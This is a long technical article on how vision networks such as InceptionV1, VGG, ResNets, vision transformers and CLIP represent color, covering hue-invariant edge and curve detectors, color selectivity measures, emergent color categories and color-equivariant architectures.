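The detector responds equally to red above cyan and to yellow above blue, but color still affects its response. It responds twice as strongly to a line with different colors on its two sides as to the same line on gray. Removing the color from a photograph would therefore lower the detector's response, but hardly change that of a brightness edge filter.

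Inhibition makes the detector more selective for orientation. With excitation alone, the detector would still give 0.5 for the tilted border, and it would respond as strongly to the speckle as to a clean horizontal border. Brightness-edge detectors work similarly. According to *Curve Detectors*, perpendicular lines in conv2d0 inhibit edge detectors in conv2d1, and a line or curve detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture.

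As the last row of the table shows, the sketch misses a dark line that crosses a color border, such as a twig in front of the edge of a red roof. A trained unit with weaker inhibition would still respond to it. Olah and colleagues show which connections are excitatory and which are inhibitory, but they do not report testing the line detectors on colored images, so hue invariance is a prediction from the circuit.

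Perpendicular detail doesn't always inhibit line and curve detectors. In later layers, their feature visualizations contain short strokes at right angles to the main line, which the circuits researchers call combing. The researchers offer several possible explanations but don't clearly favor any of them. One is that many curved objects, such as wheels and clock faces, have spokes or marks that meet the curve at right angles. A color border at right angles to the line has no such obvious link with lines or curves.

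### Boundary detectors in mixed3b

An object's outline often separates two colors, but it can also separate two textures or two levels of brightness. Boundary detectors in mixed3b combine several of these cues. The most important may be a change from fine to coarse texture, which high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a respond to.

A change in frequency is not enough to identify a boundary. The article *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that these detectors often respond at the edge of an object, but also where there is no object edge, such as at the text of a watermark. A change in color is not enough either, because color also changes from stripe to stripe within a striped shirt.

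Combining cues helps because they rarely mislead in the same place. Suppose 10% of positions in an image lie on a boundary, and a change in frequency occurs at 60% of boundary positions and 10% of others. Suppose the same is true of a change in color, and that the two changes occur independently of each other, both among boundary positions and among the rest. A position with one of these changes has a 40% chance of being on a boundary if nothing is known about the other. A position with both has an 80% chance.

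For this purpose, the direction of each change matters little. A brown dog on a smooth green lawn has a boundary on its left side and another on its right, and the order of colors and textures is reversed between them. The circuits researchers find that boundary detectors largely ignore the direction of a change in color or frequency and respond to the fact that there is one. A simplified boundary detector for a vertical outline could therefore compute

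$$y=\max\big(0,\;|F|+|C|+|B|-1\big)$$

where $F$, $C$ and $B$ are the differences in frequency, color and brightness between left and right, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The values below illustrate it:

| Left and right | $F$ | $C$ | $B$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown fur, smooth green lawn | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| smooth green lawn, brown fur | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1 |
| watermark text, plain sky | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
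| sunlit wall, same wall in shadow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each absolute value represents a pair of earlier units that detect opposite changes, like the pair of filters behind a complex Gabor unit. Treating a color change as a signed difference along a single axis is a simplification. The detector can add contrast units of several hues, or use the black-and-white versus color units of mixed3a, which already respond similarly to different hues. Adding two of these mixed3a units with opposite orientations removes the remaining information about which side is colored.

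Boundary detectors can ignore the colors on either side of an outline, but they still depend on its orientation. In an experiment on symmetry, Olah and colleagues trained a network roughly modeled on InceptionV1 in which half the units had 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be independent of rotation. The network classified images very poorly because they made no effort to tune it, but boundary detectors formed among the units with rotated copies.

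Some boundary units prefer particular content on one side. Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, but more strongly if there is fur on one side. Gorton's sparse autoencoder split it into a generic boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. A unit could also combine a generic boundary feature with one that prefers certain colors, so we can say only that boundary detectors largely ignore color.

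### Tests of curve detectors with colored curves

The circuits researchers report a direct test with color only for curve detectors. They drew artificial curves with many orientations and radii and measured how strongly each one activated the curve detectors in mixed3b. They then varied whether the shapes were filled and whether they had color. Photographs had already suggested that lighting and color make little difference, and the researchers report that the drawn curves confirmed this.

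*Curve Detectors* describes the result in words and doesn't state how much the response changed from one color to another. The best of the drawn curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. A detector could therefore respond far above average to curves of every color and still respond much more strongly to some colors than to others.

Colored curves usually differ from their background in brightness too. If brightness is the unweighted average of the three color channels, a yellow curve on black has a brightness contrast of 0.67 and a blue one 0.33, so a detector with no color inputs would respond to both. To test whether a detector sums its inputs over hues, researchers would have to draw curves between two equally bright colors and rotate both hues around the color wheel in small steps. If the detector adds six hues evenly and its response is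 proportional to the total, the response should vary by about 13%. Gray curves would then show how much of the normal response depends on color.

The optimized images of curve detectors suggest that color affects how strongly the detectors respond. The images have bright, opposite hues on the two sides of the curve, which the circuits researchers interpret as a preference for a change in color at its edge. The detectors could still be invariant to hue if many pairs of hues worked equally well, but this preference would not fit the stronger claim that color has no effect. Line detectors similarly respond more to a line with a color change across it, whatever the two hues are.

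Photographs provide weaker evidence. One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves of the wrong orientation, without seeing how strongly each activated unit 379 of mixed3b. The groups separated clearly by activation, although the categories were not based on color. If the unit required a certain hue, many good curves in other hues should have activated it weakly. But across the whole dataset, most of the images that would count as curves did activate it weakly. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labeling errors and the rarity of clear curves. Sorting the weak cases by color would show whether hue accounts for any of them.

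Barely visible changes in a drawn curve's orientation or radius could also shift a detector's response by several standard deviations. A test with only a few colors could miss similar jumps between neighboring hues.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared hand-built copies of the curve detectors with the originals on artificial curves. The copies approximated the originals across a range of orientations and radii but were less robust to color and texture. This suggests that connecting short lines into a curve is not enough to make a detector tolerate different colors, and that the trained network gets this tolerance from additional connections, perhaps like those from contrast units to line detectors. Gorton later tested new curve features on the same kind of artificial curves, again varying orientation and radius but not color.

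### Hue in the rest of the layer

If a line detector gives the same output for red above cyan and yellow above blue, that output can't be used to tell them apart. The layer as a whole still preserves the difference as long as other units at the same position respond differently to the two. Conv2d2 has color contrast and color center-surround units as well as line detectors, and mixed3b has both kinds of color unit as well as boundary detectors.

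A layer needs only a few units that ignore hue, because separate contrast units can supply the color information. Suppose a layer has one line detector that ignores hue and six contrast units that follow the rectified cosine. For a color change halfway between red and yellow, the line detector indicates a horizontal border, and the red and yellow units each output 0.87 while the others output 0. The ratio of these two outputs gives the hue of the change, and their size gives its strength. A unit in the next layer can combine the line detector with the right contrast units to detect a horizontal border between particular colors, or use the line detector alone to detect a horizontal border in any color.

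Cadena and colleagues found both kinds of unit side by side in VGG-19. To find out what a unit ignores, they jointly optimized a batch of images so that each activated the unit strongly but differed as much as possible from the others. They measured difference using the preceding layer's activity, and accepted only batches whose average activation was above 90% of the maximum.

They describe two units in conv3_1, the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-19. One responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its field of view, across many color combinations and different sizes. The other responds to a dark grid on a brighter background, whatever the grid's position or angle. Its response depends on the color of the grid but not on the color of the background.

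The tolerance came from training. For all 256 units in that layer, the images in a batch could become at least twice as different without the average response falling below 90%. Units in a copy of the network with random weights tolerated much less variation. These measurements combine every kind of tolerance, so they don't show how many units ignore hue in particular. The early layers of a second network, ResNet-50, had far less tolerance for changes in a texture's position, so how much units ignore also varies with the architecture.

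The average change across a layer's units can therefore be a misleading measure of whether the layer has discarded hue. If a hue shift changes the output of only 24 of the 480 units in mixed3b, 95% of the layer is hue-invariant, but those 24 units may carry enough information to identify the hue. To find out whether a layer has discarded hue, researchers have to try to recover it from all the units together.

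## How much color remains in texture and object units

Beyond the first few layers, a unit's weights are too far removed from the red, green and blue inputs to show how the unit depends on color. Researchers instead look at the photographs that excite the unit, or change the colors in those photographs and record how its response changes. Most of this work has used AlexNet and the VGG networks, which were trained on the same ImageNet photographs as InceptionV1.

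### A color index from the most exciting patches

The color selectivity index in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, from 2017, starts with an average image for each unit. The average includes up to 100 image patches that excite the unit to at least 70% of its maximum, and patches that excite it more count more:

$$\text{average image}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j I_j$$

Here $I_j$ is a patch and $w_j$ is the unit's response to it as a fraction of the maximum. The pixels of the average image form a cloud of points in color space. Principal component analysis finds the direction $v$ in which this cloud extends furthest, giving more weight to pixels on which the patches agree. The index is the angle between $v$ and the gray axis $b$, divided by 90 degrees:

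$$\alpha=\frac{1}{90^\circ}\arccos\frac{|b\cdot v|}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

An average image that varies only from dark to light scores 0, and one that varies only in color scores 1. These are the values for average images with just two colors, if the color space is a simple rotation of red, green and blue:

| Colors in the average image | Angle | Index |
|---|---|---|
| white and black | 0° | 0 |
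| red and black | 55° | 0.61 |
| gray and a slightly reddish gray | 55° | 0.61 |
| red and cyan | 71° | 0.78 |
| red and green | 90° | 1 |

Red and green score higher than red and cyan because red and cyan also differ in brightness. The size of the color difference does not affect the score, so a faint reddish tint scores as high as pure red on black.

This index gave the earlier figures of about 40% color-selective units in the first layer and 20% in deeper ones. Those figures are for VGG-M, a classifier with five convolutional layers. In its second layer, 30% of units are color-selective. Although the share halves from the first layer to the deeper ones, the number of color-selective units rises from about 38 to about 100 per layer, because the first layer has 96 units and the deeper ones have 512 each. One color-selective unit in the fourth layer responds to red mushrooms. Two related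 networks, VGG-F and VGG-S, gave similar results.

The index misses some units that depend on color. A black-and-white unit responds most strongly to gray patches, so it scores close to 0, as does a brightness edge filter that ignores color. A unit that responds equally to red and cyan can also score 0, because red and cyan patches average to gray.

Other units may score too high. If a unit detects only the shape and seeds of a strawberry, the photographs that activate it most will still be red. Flachot (2022) raises this objection in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* and adds that averaging many patches can blur the complicated patterns that late units respond to. The preferred hues of VGG-M's units match the color biases of ImageNet. This may be because training adapted the units to common colors, or because the index is measuring the colors of the photographs.

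### Responses to recolored images

Comparing color photographs with gray copies avoids part of this problem. In 2017, Engilberge and colleagues counted a VGG-19 unit as color-sensitive if its average responses to the two versions differed by more than twice the standard deviation of such differences in its layer. The share of color-sensitive units was close to 7.1% in every layer.

This figure is a poor measure of how the differences change with depth, because the threshold adapts to each layer. Halving every difference in a layer would leave the count unchanged, and if the differences followed a normal distribution around zero, 4.6% of the units would pass whatever the size of the differences. The average size of the differences is more informative, and it declines toward the deeper layers. Flachot also suspects that the count was low because the photographs showed objects with no typical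 color, such as planes and sheep.

Engilberge and colleagues then showed the color-sensitive units 100 plain images, each filled with one hue. Most units had one or two peaks around the color wheel. Some of the others are of the kinds that the 2017 index can miss:

| Unit of VGG-19 | Response to plain hues |
|---|---|
| 25 in conv5_4 | yellow; its most exciting photographs all show buses |
| 611 in fc6 | red and green |
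| 192 in conv4_4 | nearly every hue except one |

AlexNet reportedly led to similar conclusions. It has a purple unit in its second layer, a red one in its fourth, and two in its fifth whose preference resembles that of the yellow-bus unit. However, a plain image contains no borders, so a unit that needs a contrast between two colors hardly responds to it. Some color-sensitive units did not respond to any of the 100 images.

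Flachot tested units of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 by recoloring photographs without changing the shapes in them. For each unit, Flachot found the patch among 1.2 million training photographs that activated it most, divided the patch into segments by color, and changed the color of one segment at a time, keeping the pattern of light and dark the same. Some deep units preferred up to three hues, each in a different part of the patch. Others preferred two hues in the same segment, usually about 180 degrees apart.

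In all three networks, the response to color peaked in the last convolutional layers. The 2017 figures declined, but the methods measure different things. A deep unit may respond strongly to the right color only if the right shape is also present, and plain images and blurred averages both remove the shape. Flachot's method is therefore probably better for late units, but it is limited by using a single patch per unit. A unit that responds strongly to its best picture of a bus only when the picture contains yellow might still respond to a taxi of any color.

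### Color units in newer networks

The decline with depth also appears in other kinds of network. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) studied four vision transformers, in which every part of the image can affect every other part from the first layer on. They used an automatic method to label each unit with the English word that best fit the images that activated it most. They kept the more reliable labels, which covered about 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each layer.

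In the first layer of the vision transformers, color words were the most common category, and "green" alone applied to 19 units of one network. By the last layer, color words had almost disappeared. ResNet50, a convolutional network, showed the same decline. Vision transformers don't have small filters, so such filters are not the only cause of the decline.

Each unit gets only one word as its label, though. A unit for ladybugs would count as an animal unit even if it responded only to red ones. So a fifth of the units could depend on color even though the last layer has almost no color labels. When Dorszewski and colleagues further trained three of the transformers to recognize bird species or blood cells, the share of color labels rose.

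CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) studied a version whose image encoder resembles a ResNet. They took the 100 image patches that most excited each unit and measured how much its response dropped when they removed the color. The share of color-selective units was slightly lower than is usual for object recognition networks. They suggest that learning to read text in images may have turned some color units into pattern units. The hues that the color-selective units prefer still correlate closely with those in ImageNet (0.965).

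### Texture and object units of InceptionV1

There seem to be no published values of these indices for InceptionV1. The evidence on its individual texture and object units is more scattered, and some of it comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

The unit for black-and-white portraits depends on the absence of color. In mixed4d, an autoencoder found color features and a feature for white fur, though these are combinations of units. Some of the network's food detectors must also depend on color, since the network often misclassifies food in gray photographs.

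Unit 379 of mixed3b, a curve detector, appears to respond to curves in photographs largely regardless of color. The unit that responds most to mosaics may also respond without color, since optimizing an image for it and a black-and-white unit together produced a colorless mosaic. But that image doesn't show how strongly the mosaic unit responded, or whether a colored mosaic would have activated it more.

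Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, studied whole layers of five networks, including GoogLeNet. They showed the networks 50 objects in 12 colors of equal brightness and saturation. For each object, they compared a layer's activity for every pair of colors, which gives 66 similarities. They then correlated these similarities between objects. A high correlation means the layer represents colors in the same way whatever the object.

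Two simple units illustrate what can change:

| Image | Unit for yellow | Unit for yellow buses |
|---|---|---|
| yellow bus | 1 | 1 |
| blue bus | 0 | 0 |
| yellow cup | 1 | 0 |
| blue cup | 0 | 0 |

The difference between yellow and blue is 1 for both objects in the first unit, but only for the bus in the second. A layer full of units like the second would arrange colors differently for each object.

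In all five networks, color and form were nearly independent in the early layers and interacted more in the higher ones. The effect was much stronger in trained networks than in untrained ones. Taylor and Xu also used plain silhouettes to check whether differences in surface texture could explain the results.

Any single figure for a deep layer's color dependence is hard to interpret because a unit's response to color can depend on shape. The yellow-bus unit would appear fully color selective in a test with images of buses, but its selectivity would go undetected in a test with cups. A color index for InceptionV1's later layers would therefore need images with the shapes that each unit prefers, as in Flachot's experiments.

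### Color categories in a network trained on objects

Color also remains in the combined activity of a deep layer. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, asked whether that activity divides the color wheel into categories, as people divide it into red, orange, yellow and so on. They replaced the output layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and kept the other weights fixed. They trained the new layer to sort images of a colored word into four to nine classes, each a narrow band of hues. They then presented all the hues in between and recorded where the output switched from one class to the next.

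The important step was to shift the training bands and repeat the procedure. Suppose the deep layer represents the hues from 0 to 60 degrees by a single number $p$, and the output switches halfway between the values of $p$ for the two training hues. If $p$ rises evenly with hue, the border moves with the training hues. If $p$ stays at 0 up to 25 degrees, rises to 1 by 35 degrees and stays there, the border doesn't move:

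| Training hues | Border if $p$ rises evenly | Border if $p$ has a step |
|---|---|---|
| 10° and 50° | 30° | 30° |
| 20° and 58° | 39° | 30° |

Many of the network's borders stayed roughly in place across runs, and counting them over all the runs gave seven peaks around the color wheel. To test how categorical the borders were, de Vries and colleagues compared pairs of runs and measured how far one had to shift to match the other. The distribution of these shifts overlapped by 74% with that of a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48% with that of a simulation in which borders moved with the training bands. It differed significantly from both, so the network does have color categories, but their borders are not sharp. Larger networks of the same type had similar borders.

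De Vries and colleagues also used a second method to search for borders without using the first set. If a category is real, a new output layer should quickly learn to put two hues from opposite ends of the category into one class. They started with 100 random sets of seven borders, kept the sets that allowed the fastest learning, and recombined them over about 40 generations. Twelve searches ended close to the original borders, except for the border between green and turquoise, which had also been the least distinct in the first experiment.

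For comparison, ten people matched a color in the middle of a screen to one of seven colored disks, whose hues also shifted between trials. The borders between their color categories also stayed largely in place. In both people and the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow and broadest in the greens. De Vries and colleagues conclude that the borders largely agree. Ten observers are enough to show this similarity but hardly enough to establish exactly where each border lies.

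Another experiment tested color and shape together, using line drawings of objects filled with uniform colors. A new output layer learned 14 objects, each in its own narrow band of hues, with two bands in each color category. The network usually recognized an object in other hues of the same category, but in most cases accuracy fell steeply beyond the category's borders. Because two objects shared each category, the new output layer also had to use shape to tell them apart. The last layer of ResNet-18 therefore contains color and shape information in a form that a simple readout can combine.

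The colors of the photographs may explain part of the result. When de Vries and colleagues grouped ImageNet's colors with a standard clustering method, the groups accounted for some of the borders. But the photographs' colors can't explain all of it, because a network trained on the same images to distinguish natural from man-made scenes divided the hues differently.

*Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) largely confirmed the finding with another method. A linear classifier learned to pick the one image out of four that had a different color, using the activity the images caused in a fixed network. The training colors were random, so they could not impose categories. In the test, two images had the same test color, and the other two had typical colors of two categories, such as red and orange. If the classifier picked the orange image as the odd one out,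 the test color counted as red.

Akbarinia compared the results with published human color names for 209 standard color samples, using eight names. Networks trained on ImageNet matched people on up to 76% of the samples. CLIP's image layers matched them on 89%, and CLIP with its text part matched them on 95%. The comparison included ResNet50 and a vision transformer, so the result extends beyond convolutional networks.

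Akbarinia attributes CLIP's advantage to language, but CLIP also learned from 400 million images, far more than ImageNet contains, and the extra images could have contributed. The question was still open in May 2026, when Gokan and Shapiro presented *Alignment and Refinement* at a conference. It proposes two complementary ways in which simple color categories could develop into complex ones.

Akbarinia's results also weaken the claim that the categories lie in the network itself. Networks with different color categories could have similar continuous responses, and the differences appeared only when the readout had to assign each hue to a single category. Part of the sharpness of a category border may therefore come from this forced choice.

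### Decodable color and its effect on the output

These readouts are examples of linear decoding. A decoder estimates some property $h$ of the image, such as its redness, from the activity $x$ of a layer:

$$\hat h=a\cdot x+c$$

Researchers fit the weights $a$ and the constant $c$ without changing the network. If the estimate is accurate on new images, one weighted sum can extract the property from the layer. Wang and colleagues found a result of the same kind when a linear classifier separated color from grayscale images with 82% accuracy.

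Feature inversion instead tries to reconstruct the whole image from a layer's activity. One method searches for an image that causes the same activity, with constraints that favor natural-looking pictures. Another trains a second network to convert activity back into images with minimal error. With either method, some of the reconstructed color can come from what is typical of photographs rather than from the layer. For example, a second network trained on many pictures of bananas can color a banana yellow from its shape alone. Inverting the activity for a blue banana would separate the two sources, since blue would have to come from the layer and yellow from the second network's training.

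De Vries and colleagues argue that the color categories probably help with object recognition, because they appear in the layer from which the network computes the object's category. This is plausible, but decoding can't establish it. Suppose a layer has two units, one for shape ($s$) and one for hue ($h$), and the next layer computes

$$z=1\cdot s+0\cdot h$$

A decoder with weights of 0 and 1 recovers the hue perfectly, yet changing the hue never changes $z$.

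Trained networks can carry such unused information. InceptionV1 computes its 1,000 category scores from 1,024 values, so these values can change in at least 24 independent directions without affecting any score. In practice, information is more often partly used than entirely unused. For example, a color signal can have a large effect on the score for lemons and almost none on the score for chairs.

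Color can reach a deep layer even in a network that was never trained to use it, because random filters pass some color information on. When Taylor and Xu gave AlexNet random weights, the 12 colors of two example objects still formed an orderly ellipse in the second-to-last layer.

A trained network such as CLIP can fail to name a color that it identifies in other images. Arias and colleagues showed CLIP colored shapes on colored backgrounds, and it chose the right color name for the shape 83% of the time. When they showed it color names printed in a different color on white, such as "green" in red letters, it chose the color of the letters in only 17% of cases and the written word in 81%. When the image was a white, gray or black shape on a colored background, CLIP almost always gave the background's color as the color of the shape, although its early layers contain many units that respond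 to white, gray or black.

To find out whether a network uses color, researchers have to change the color and observe the output. Flachot tested AlexNet and VGG networks on the recolored images and found that accuracy was lowest when the hue was about 90 degrees from the original, lower even than for gray copies of the same images. Accuracy fell most for images to which color-sensitive units respond strongly. The networks must therefore use hue itself, not just the presence of color, to recognize at least some objects.

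To make this test more specific for InceptionV1, researchers could use a decoder to find the combination of units in mixed4d that best indicates yellow, then reduce the activity along it while the network classifies an unaltered photograph of a lemon. If the score for "lemon" fell much further than after an equally large change in a random direction, the network would be using the signal the decoder found.

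## Why training keeps some color information and drops the rest

Training by gradient descent, which has no rule specific to color, strengthens a color signal only if later layers can use that signal to lower the error.

Take a minimal classifier for lemons. It receives evidence $s$ from shape and a hue signal $h=vx$, which an earlier unit computes from an input $x$. Its probability for "lemon" is

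$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+wh)}}$$

If the photograph does show a lemon, the error is $-\log p$, and gradient descent changes the two color weights in proportion to

$$\text{later weight } w:\ (1-p)\,h \qquad\quad \text{earlier weight } v:\ (1-p)\,w\,x$$

The change to $v$ is proportional to $w$, so if the later layer doesn't use hue, $w$ is zero and $v$ doesn't change. Both changes are also proportional to $1-p$, the gap between the output and the correct answer. When $w$ is near zero and shape provides no evidence, $p$ is about 0.5. With strong evidence from shape ($s=4$), $p$ rises to 0.98 and the change to $w$ is about 28 times smaller. How useful color is to the network therefore depends on what the other features already provide.

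A signal that nothing uses can also persist, because removing it wouldn't reduce the training error that gradient descent minimizes. Some training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and slowly erases unused signals. Without weight decay, color information that the random starting weights happened to pass on can remain.

### Gray photographs and networks trained on them

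*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* reports a preliminary test of how much the classifier VGG-M depends on color, using a subset of ImageNet. The network's first guess was wrong for 27.50% of the original photographs and 51.12% of the gray copies. The correct category was missing from its top five guesses for 10.14% of the originals and 26.37% of the gray copies.

Two effects contribute to this increase. A gray photograph of a lemon contains less information about what it shows. It is also an unusual input for a network trained mostly on color photographs, because it silences color units that later layers expect to be active. Write $E(a\to b)$ for the error of a network trained on $a$ and tested on $b$. The increase is then the sum of two parts:

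$$\underbrace{E(\text{gray}\to\text{gray})-E(\text{color}\to\text{color})}_{\text{lost information}}\;+\;\underbrace{E(\text{color}\to\text{gray})-E(\text{gray}\to\text{gray})}_{\text{unfamiliar input}}$$

The VGG-M experiment gives only the total, 23.6 percentage points for the first guess. To separate the parts, researchers have to train a second network on gray images. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, did this with ResNets on six smaller data sets. These are the errors in percent:

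| Data set | Trained on color | Trained on gray | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (mixed objects) | 32.7 | 33.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 7.9 | 8.5 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 25.4 | 24.7 | −0.7 |
| Oxford Pets | 31.5 | 30.4 | −1.1 |
| STL-10 (mixed objects) | 18.6 | 18.7 | +0.1 |

Every difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. On these data sets, a network trained without color does about as well as one trained with it. Much of VGG-M's loss may therefore come from the unfamiliar input, but the comparison can't show how much. ImageNet includes fruit and prepared dishes, for which color is probably more informative than for cars and pets.

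Harris and colleagues also trained small networks on color and gray versions of CIFAR-10. Color generally improved accuracy, most of all in the networks with the fewest layers. This fits the lemon example, because a network that can't compute complex shapes makes more errors that color can correct.

### Shifting the hues

Shifting an image's hues changes its colors without removing them. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) shifted the hues of test photographs by angles from −180 to 180 degrees. Averaged over all the shifts, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet fell from 69.7% to 54.7%. On Flowers-102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 13.4%.

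So these networks rely on hue, very heavily for flowers. Training with color jitter helps show whether they need it. Jitter randomly changes the colors of the training images, which makes hue an unreliable guide to the category. With jitter, the ImageNet network reached 69.4% on the original photographs, 0.3 points less than without it, and 67.1% on the shifted ones. On Flowers-102, accuracy with jitter was 68.8% on the original photographs, slightly higher than without it, and 68.4% on the shifted ones.

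The ordinary networks had learned to use hue because it was available and lowered the training error. When jitter made hue unreliable, training produced other features that worked nearly as well. But jitter also adds variety to the training images, which reduces overfitting, especially in a small data set such as Flowers-102. That benefit could hide a loss from giving up hue. A jittered photograph still has colored and colorless areas, so these results provide little evidence about the relative value of black-and-white and color units.

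Lengyel and colleagues also built two artificial tasks in which they controlled how much color mattered. In the first, a network had to name both a handwritten digit and its color, for a total of 30 classes, some with very few examples. An ordinary network got 71.6% right. Two networks that ignored hue got 24% and 29%, close to the 33% expected from recognizing every digit and guessing among three colors.

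In the second task, the network identified only the digit, but each digit had a typical hue, and the actual hues varied around it with an adjustable standard deviation. A network that kept hue did better than a similar one that discarded it when the standard deviation was below about 48 degrees, and worse when it was above. At the higher values, hue carried little information about the digit, and keeping it used capacity that could have gone to shape.

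### Sharing features across hues

A network can detect the same pattern in every hue with one set of learned weights, rather than relying on particular hues or ignoring hue. InceptionV1 learned families of units that roughly do this. Lengyel and colleagues cite those families as a reason to build this ability into a network, particularly into its first layers.

Their method turns each first-layer filter around the gray axis of color space. For a turn of 120 degrees, the rotation only moves the three channels around:

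$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}R\\G\\B\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}B\\R\\G\end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating hues by 120 degrees turns a filter half with red, green and blue weights of +1, −0.5 and −0.5, which prefers red, into one with weights of −0.5, +1 and −0.5, which prefers green. A second rotation produces one that prefers blue, so the network gets three filters by learning one. In later layers, the three versions swap places whenever the image's hues rotate by 120 degrees. At some depth, the network keeps only the largest of the three responses, and from there on it responds identically to the original and rotated images.

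The table gives the percent accuracy of several networks, first on the original photographs and then averaged over all hue shifts. The first layer of the color-invariant network replaces the colors with a quantity meant to stay stable when the lighting changes.

| Network | Flowers-102 | Stanford Cars | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 / 13.4 | 76.5 / 55.6 | 71.3 / 47.0 | 69.7 / 54.7 |
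| Ordinary, with color jitter | 68.8 / 68.4 | 80.6 / 80.7 | 69.2 / 69.1 | 69.4 / 67.1 |
| Color-invariant | 68.7 / 59.0 | 79.5 / 78.7 | 38.8 / 37.1 | 65.8 / 64.6 |
| Shared across hues, first two stages | 68.4 / 33.3 | 77.1 / 68.2 | 72.2 / 62.1 | 70.0 / 62.3 |
| Shared across hues, all stages | 68.2 / 33.3 | 76.2 / 67.2 | 71.4 / 59.0 | 66.9 / 56.9 |

Sharing in only the first two stages of the ResNet doesn't reduce accuracy on these original photographs, but sharing in every stage lowers ImageNet accuracy by almost 3 points. This suggests that early layers can treat all hues alike, while later layers benefit from features tied to particular colors. Lengyel and colleagues expected this, and found that sharing in late stages helped mainly on data sets where ordinary networks had the most color-selective units.

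Some of the accuracy lost on ImageNet may also come from using narrower networks. Extra copies need extra weights, so the researchers reduced the number of channels to keep the total number of weights about equal. A ResNet-18 with sharing in all stages has a base width of 55 channels instead of 64. The computation still grows, from 3.6 billion multiplications and additions per image to 7.4 billion with two shared stages and 10.3 billion with four.

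The networks with sharing did better on shifted hues than the ordinary one but worse than the one trained with jitter. Three versions protect only against hue shifts close to 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and accuracy drops in between. Combining sharing and jitter worked well on Flowers-102, with 74.2% accuracy on the original photographs. But the color-invariant network with jitter reached 75.1%, so even classifying flowers doesn't clearly require a network to keep hue. The same color-invariant layer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than 30 points. The networks trained on gray copies didn't have a comparable loss there, so the layer probably discards useful information besides hue.

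Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette changed the method because a turned color can lie outside the range of possible pixel values. Pure red turned by 90 degrees in this way becomes roughly (0.33, 0.91, −0.24), and no pixel can have a negative value. They shift the hues of the image instead of the filter, which avoids the problem at any angle. With four hues, their network had an error of 20.4% on Stanford Cars, compared with 25.4% for an ordinary network and 24.7% for one trained on gray. On Oxford Pets, the errors were 27.4%, 31.5% and 30.4%, in the same order. Their network did worse than the other two on CIFAR-100 (34.7%) and STL-10 (20.7%). On ImageNet, a version with three hues was about as good as an ordinary network, with errors of 30.3% and 30.7% in one training run each.

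The networks in the car result also combine the hue versions at the end, so turning every hue in an image by 90 degrees doesn't change their output. This means they can't be using "red" as evidence for a particular model of car. They may instead be using contrasts between colors, such as the border between a car body and a background of equal brightness, which a gray copy loses. InceptionV1's line detectors, which add contrast units of every hue, can use color in the same way. Processing four hue versions also takes more computation per image, which could explain part of the gain.

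Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette also shared features across levels of saturation and lightness, but this worked only approximately. Unlike hue, these two have a lowest and a highest value. If a saturation of 0.8 goes up by 0.5, it stops at 1, and going back down by 0.5 gives 0.5 instead of 0.8. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, removed this error by treating the value as the height of a point on a circle. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is

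$$\text{saturation}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sin\theta$$

A shift becomes a rotation by $\theta$, and rotating back always restores the original value. On synthetic images with shifted hue, saturation and lightness, an ordinary network had an error rate of 55.4%, while the new network made no errors. On Oxford Pets photographs with the saturation reduced by 0.5, the best version of the new network had an error rate of 38.9%, compared with 57.9% for an ordinary network and 41.4% for the best network trained with altered images. On Caltech-101, however, a network trained with altered images had a lower error rate than the new network, 35.5% compared with 40.0%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that representing shifts this way can reduce accuracy when the test colors differ little from the training colors.

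Which color property is worth sharing across depends on what varies in the data. In a set of tissue images from several hospitals, saturation differs between hospitals. Sharing across saturations reduced the error rate on these images from 28.9% to 12.1%, while sharing across four hues reduced it only to 27.5%.

### Changing the task

How useful color is also depends on what the network has to predict. De Vries and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same images, one to classify objects and the other to classify natural and man-made scenes. The networks divided the color wheel differently, so the labels must have had some influence on the borders between colors.

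The two tasks differ in how much information they require as well as in subject. Choosing between two kinds of scene requires at most 1 bit, whereas choosing among 1,000 kinds of object can require about 10. The scene network might have divided hues differently because the colors of sky, grass and concrete are more useful for its task than those of fruit and birds, or because the task required fewer distinctions of any kind. Training a network on 1,000 kinds of scene would help separate these explanations.

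Brightness might also influence the borders, because yellow is much brighter than blue at full saturation. De Vries and colleagues repeated the experiment on the object network with distracting patches and backgrounds of varying brightness. The borders moved a little, but the categories remained.

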